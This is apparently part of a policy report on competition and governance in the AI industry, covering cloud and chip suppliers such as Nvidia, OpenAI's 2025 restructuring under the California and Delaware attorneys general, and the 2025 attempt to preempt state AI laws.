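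The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, defends workers' right to change jobs. CCIA's *Hiring is Not a Merger* adds that non-exclusive licenses leave a start-up's technology available to others. The licenses do legally allow this, but AI models go out of date within months, so a license soon loses value without the team that improves the model.

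The argument about investors is stronger. They back risky start-ups partly because a large company may later pay for the team, and Inflection's investors might have lost money without Microsoft's deal. A rule requiring notice of large hiring deals would preserve most of that incentive, because the agencies could still allow harmless ones.

### Suppliers that also compete

Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most labs rent from a cloud company. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes AI as a stack of layers, including chips, cloud services and models, and finds that several are highly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. All three also develop their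 own AI models.

Suppose a cloud company with its own AI model earns $20 by renting a lab the capacity to serve one customer. If it refuses, it loses the $20, but the customer may switch to the cloud company's model and bring in $100. If one in four customers would switch, refusing brings in $25 on average, which is more than the $20 lost. If only one in ten would, because the others choose a third company's model, refusing brings in $10 and loses money. Refusing also loses money if the lab can rent from another cloud. The company's incentive to favor its own model therefore depends on how many good models and suppliers there are.

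A supplier that owns part of an AI lab has less reason to withhold supplies from that lab and more reason to withhold them from its competitors. Nvidia's September 2025 agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI raised this concern. OpenAI in turn committed to filling its data centers with millions of Nvidia chips. Reuters reporter Godoy noted that Nvidia held more than half of the market for the chips that run AI data centers and might favor OpenAI over other customers. Nvidia said it would continue to prioritize every customer. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, called for an FTC investigation and said the deal might be structured to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

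Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to use tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025). OpenAI has also signed cloud contracts with Oracle, Google and Amazon, and in February 2026 it announced a funding round with $30 billion from Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia's. It is much harder to cut off a lab with this many suppliers than it was to cut off OpenAI in 2023.

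ProMarket argued in 2026 that small cloud providers lack the capital to strike such deals, and that developers who build on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models may tie themselves to the same large clouds. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, a proposed class action, ChatGPT subscribers allege that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted the supply of computing and raised the price they paid. They acknowledge that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for building strong models cheaply, has lowered the barrier that computing costs pose to newcomers, but say the barrier remains.

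Google can also favor its own model through the devices people use. Amit Mehta, the trial judge in the search monopoly case, let Google keep paying for default placement. In August 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project asked a federal appeals court to strengthen the remedies. Its *Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that Google is using the same payments, together with its search data, to capture markets for generative AI. Its press release, *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), says that Google pays Samsung "enormous sums" to make its Gemini assistant the default on Galaxy phones, and that Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7 percent in December 2024 to nearly 30 percent.

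That rise does not by itself show harm. ChatGPT led the market throughout, so Gemini's gains probably made the market less concentrated. Gemini also improved in that time, and market shares alone can't show how much of its growth came from quality and how much from default placement. Comparing Gemini's growth on phones where it is the default with its growth on other phones would be more informative.

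### How competitive the market is

Mehta was more optimistic in September 2025. He found well-funded competitors and "constant jockeying for a lead in quality" among AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. The American Economic Liberties Project replies that Anthropic and Meta, which he named as possible challengers to Google, have since retreated from the consumer market.

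Some economists expect AI to become a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* points to high fixed costs, such as the estimated $100 million OpenAI spent training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Others add that a company with more users collects more data and can build a better model, which attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

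Prices so far support them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Better technology accounts for much of the fall, and even a monopolist might cut its prices when its costs drop, but it would have less reason to pass on so much of the saving.

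Chinese labs add to the pressure by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a cloud of their choice. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These models make customers less dependent on OpenAI or Google, though customers still need chips to run them. Two House committee chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would remove some of that competition.

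Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The listing shows that a leading lab can raise money without selling itself to a technology giant. But the American Economic Liberties Project reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, more than twice what the listing raised. Google is easier to replace as an investor than as a supplier of computing. Few smaller labs could raise money on this scale.

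Nvidia, further up the supply chain, shows the strongest sign of market power. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, and about 93 percent of that revenue came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Labs can compete fiercely on price while their main supplier keeps more than half of its revenue as profit. Such profits are legal if they come from better chips or from demand that exceeds supply, so a monopolization case would have to show that Nvidia shut competitors out.

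High profits can also pay for research. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes new antitrust action on AI, noted that none of the government's Big Tech cases accused a company of using monopoly power to stifle AI. Google's search profits helped fund the work of its researchers who, in 2017, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, a much smaller company, built ChatGPT on that design and released it before Google had a comparable product on the market.

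## State checks on AI companies: OpenAI's restructuring and the fight over state AI laws

American merger law had little effect on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but charity law gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a direct say in OpenAI's future. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and they supervise how it uses its assets. In 2025 they helped change its plan to become a more ordinary business. That same year, Republicans in Congress and then the White House tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

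### Why OpenAI could not simply convert

Charitable assets are property that a nonprofit must by law use for its stated charitable purpose. If donors pay for an animal shelter, its directors cannot simply sell the building and open an art museum. The animals cannot sue, so the law relies on the attorney general to enforce the purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

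OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes.

Dozens of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups relied on that promise in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to halt the restructuring and move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. They modeled the request on the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers were becoming for-profit companies and California regulators demanded that the full value of their charitable assets go to independent foundations.

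In an open letter that same month, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. Neither Hepner nor the American Economic Liberties Project signed the petition or the letter, and Hepner does not appear to have commented publicly on the conversion.

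### Three structures

Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million, far less than it needed for computing, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, originally at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that OpenAI built, and Microsoft's license did not cover AGI.

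In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would give up control but hold shares, and would fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors and recruits wanted conventional shares, and that some recent investors could demand their money back if it failed to simplify its finances.

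A public benefit corporation's duty to the public is much weaker than a charity's. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the attorney general, can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit.

In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said the change followed "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. On October 28, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) analyzes.

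| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit | Company's own board | Company's board, whose directors the nonprofit appoints |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion in shares | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Duty when profit and mission conflict | Mission first | Balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise balance |
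| Control of AGI | Nonprofit | Company | Company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board.

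The foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI but can choose the whole board, which an ordinary shareholder with that stake could not do. Microsoft owns 27 percent and has no such right. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it wrote that the foundation had "ceded 74% control".

### Did the public lose money or control?

Whether the public lost money depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the details of the profit caps, so this example assumes they would have let investors collect $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually generates $3 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the old structure but gets $780 billion from its new 26 percent stake. If OpenAI generates only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old structure but gets $260 billion from the new stake. The two structures give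 the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI generates about $1.35 trillion.

The new deal is therefore better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI. A 26 percent stake would then be worth about $8 trillion, while the old structure would have given the nonprofit the overwhelming majority of the value. Zvi thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

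The foundation would also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain worried that this gives the foundation a reason to favor speed while its own committee decides whether models are safe to release.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in a company post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company". This is true, but the nonprofit now gains 26 cents of each extra dollar, when it would once have gained all of every dollar above the caps. OpenAI's better argument is that the old right to excess profits might never have paid anything, whereas the foundation already owns valuable shares and has announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks.

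The petitioners had asked for at least $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk and other investors bid for the nonprofit's assets. The foundation's stake exceeds that largely because OpenAI's valuation rose. At the $300 billion valuation reported in February 2025, its 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion. The petitioners also wanted the assets placed under independent control, which did not happen.

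Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Her stated aims were to treat the nonprofit fairly, keep it in control, and put its safety mission ahead of profit. Her announcement lists specific commitments on control and safety, but it does not estimate what the nonprofit gave up when the caps ended. It is therefore a better response to the charge that the nonprofit lost control than to the charge that it lost money.

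Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers over the company. Robert Weissman said in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'* that the nonprofit serves "at the beck and call" of the business. All but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, and the agreement only requires the foundation to have two directors from outside that board within a year. The nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not keep him out, which supports Weissman's point. But that board had full legal control, so the weakness predates the new structure.

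Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control over management. OpenAI's senior executives must now be available to meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter, and the company must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the foundation's rights. The clearest sign that the arrangement works would be the safety committee delaying a model that OpenAI wanted to sell.

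Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $45 million, had sued over its turn away from charity. The May 2026 verdict found that he had sued too late, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had misused its charitable assets. It also left the attorneys general free to enforce their agreements.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have preempted state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. The clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The House narrowly passed the bill on May 22 (Loring, Lee and Ryan, *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025).

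Hepner had opposed the clause eight days earlier, after a House committee approved it. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025), he called the bill a "sweeping and reckless attempt" to shield powerful companies, including RealPage, "from any sort of accountability". He argued that states had to act because Congress was deadlocked and federal agencies were losing capacity (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

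Hepner was right that the clause could reach pricing software, because a program that recommends rents can count as an automated decision system even if it uses no advanced AI. Rachel Miller, president of the city council in Providence, Rhode Island, said the city could no longer enforce its new ban on rent-setting algorithms, according to The Real Deal's *GOP Tax Bill Threatens Local Bans on Rent Algorithms* (2025). Jacobin's *Republicans Are Giving Rental Price-Fixing a Green Light* (2025) noted that RealPage had sharply increased its lobbying in Washington before the clause appeared.

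But Hepner went too far in saying that companies would escape any sort of accountability. The clause restricted states and cities, so the Justice Department could have continued its case against RealPage under the Sherman Act. Federal prosecutors had already used that law in 2015 to secure a guilty plea from online sellers who had agreed to fix prices with an algorithm, as ProMarket recounted.

A law like AB 325, which California enacted later that year, would probably have survived only in part. Its rules on common pricing algorithms would have been vulnerable because they single out a type of automated system. Its easier pleading standard, which is not limited to software, would have had a better chance of surviving.

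In the Senate, supporters shortened the moratorium to five years, tied it to new federal broadband money and exempted "generally applicable" laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, which Hung (2026) called a clear rejection in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. When House leaders considered trying again that November, Alvarez (2025) pointed out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that other bills generally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

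In December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose broadband money. The order named Colorado's AI Act as an example of a problematic law, according to Gibson Dunn (2025). That act targets algorithmic discrimination, such as when software treats job applicants unfairly because of their race. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called it "probably the most excessive" state law, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

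Hepner's colleague Pat Garofalo replied in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws". Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) noted that only Congress can preempt state laws. An order can still make a state law expensive to keep, through lawsuits and threats to funding.

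The federal government intervened against Colorado's law in 2026, but much of the order stalled. By June the Commerce Department had not published its list, so the Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The FTC also had not issued the policy statement the order required.

Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models, by early December 2026. Members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

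### The case for one national rule

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, conceded that federal preemption would in principle make rules consistent and compliance simpler. Small companies would benefit most because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a legal review costs $40,000 per state, reviews for ten states cost $400,000, which is a fifth of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million a year but negligible for Google. State AI laws could therefore protect the dominant companies that Hepner's organisation wants to weaken.

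Differing laws also let one state influence others. As of November 2025, 19 states were considering limits on rent-setting software (Insurance Journal, 2025). A vendor may find it cheaper to follow the strictest law everywhere than to maintain 19 versions, so a California law could determine what software landlords in Texas can buy. In the same article, Hepner defended the attention to pricing tools: "You can't talk about affordability without understanding how prices are set."

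An opinion article in the Bangor Daily News (2025) defended the moratorium by citing a failed Maine bill, which defined "algorithmic device" so broadly that it might have stopped landlords from using a spreadsheet or an online rent estimate. The article argued that this would hurt someone renting out a single property more than a company with hundreds. But the problem is the bill's definition, and a national law could define the term just as broadly. AB 325's definition is equally broad but does less harm because the law also requires an unlawful agreement or coercion.

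States can also write AI laws that demand less of small companies. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has proposed it as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Not all AI start-ups oppose state regulation. Bria, for example, submitted a statement titled "Don't Ban State AI Laws" for a September 2025 hearing of the House Judiciary Committee.

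The argument for uniform rules supports a national standard much better than it supports the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them. In an article quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the moratorium would leave states unable to act, with "no national policy as a backstop".

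### Harms that competition law does not reach

In his statement on the moratorium, Hepner defended state laws on online predators, addictive algorithms, workplace surveillance and insurance denials, most of which have little to do with market power. He does not appear to have set out a general theory of competition policy as a way to regulate AI.

An antitrust claim requires harm to competition, but many AI harms can occur in a competitive market. The Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* lists malicious deepfakes, fraud and chatbot conversations linked to suicide as AI harms. Ten rival companies could each sell a chatbot that endangers vulnerable users, and a small employer with no market power can use discriminatory hiring software. Customers' ability to switch products doesn't protect the victim of a deepfake made with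 software someone else chose.

Competition can also make safety worse if labs cut back on testing to release models first. OpenAI's charter, which the attorneys general made the new company adopt, addresses this risk by committing OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop on its own without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement between two leading labs to stop competing would invite a challenge under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Safety might not be a valid defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.
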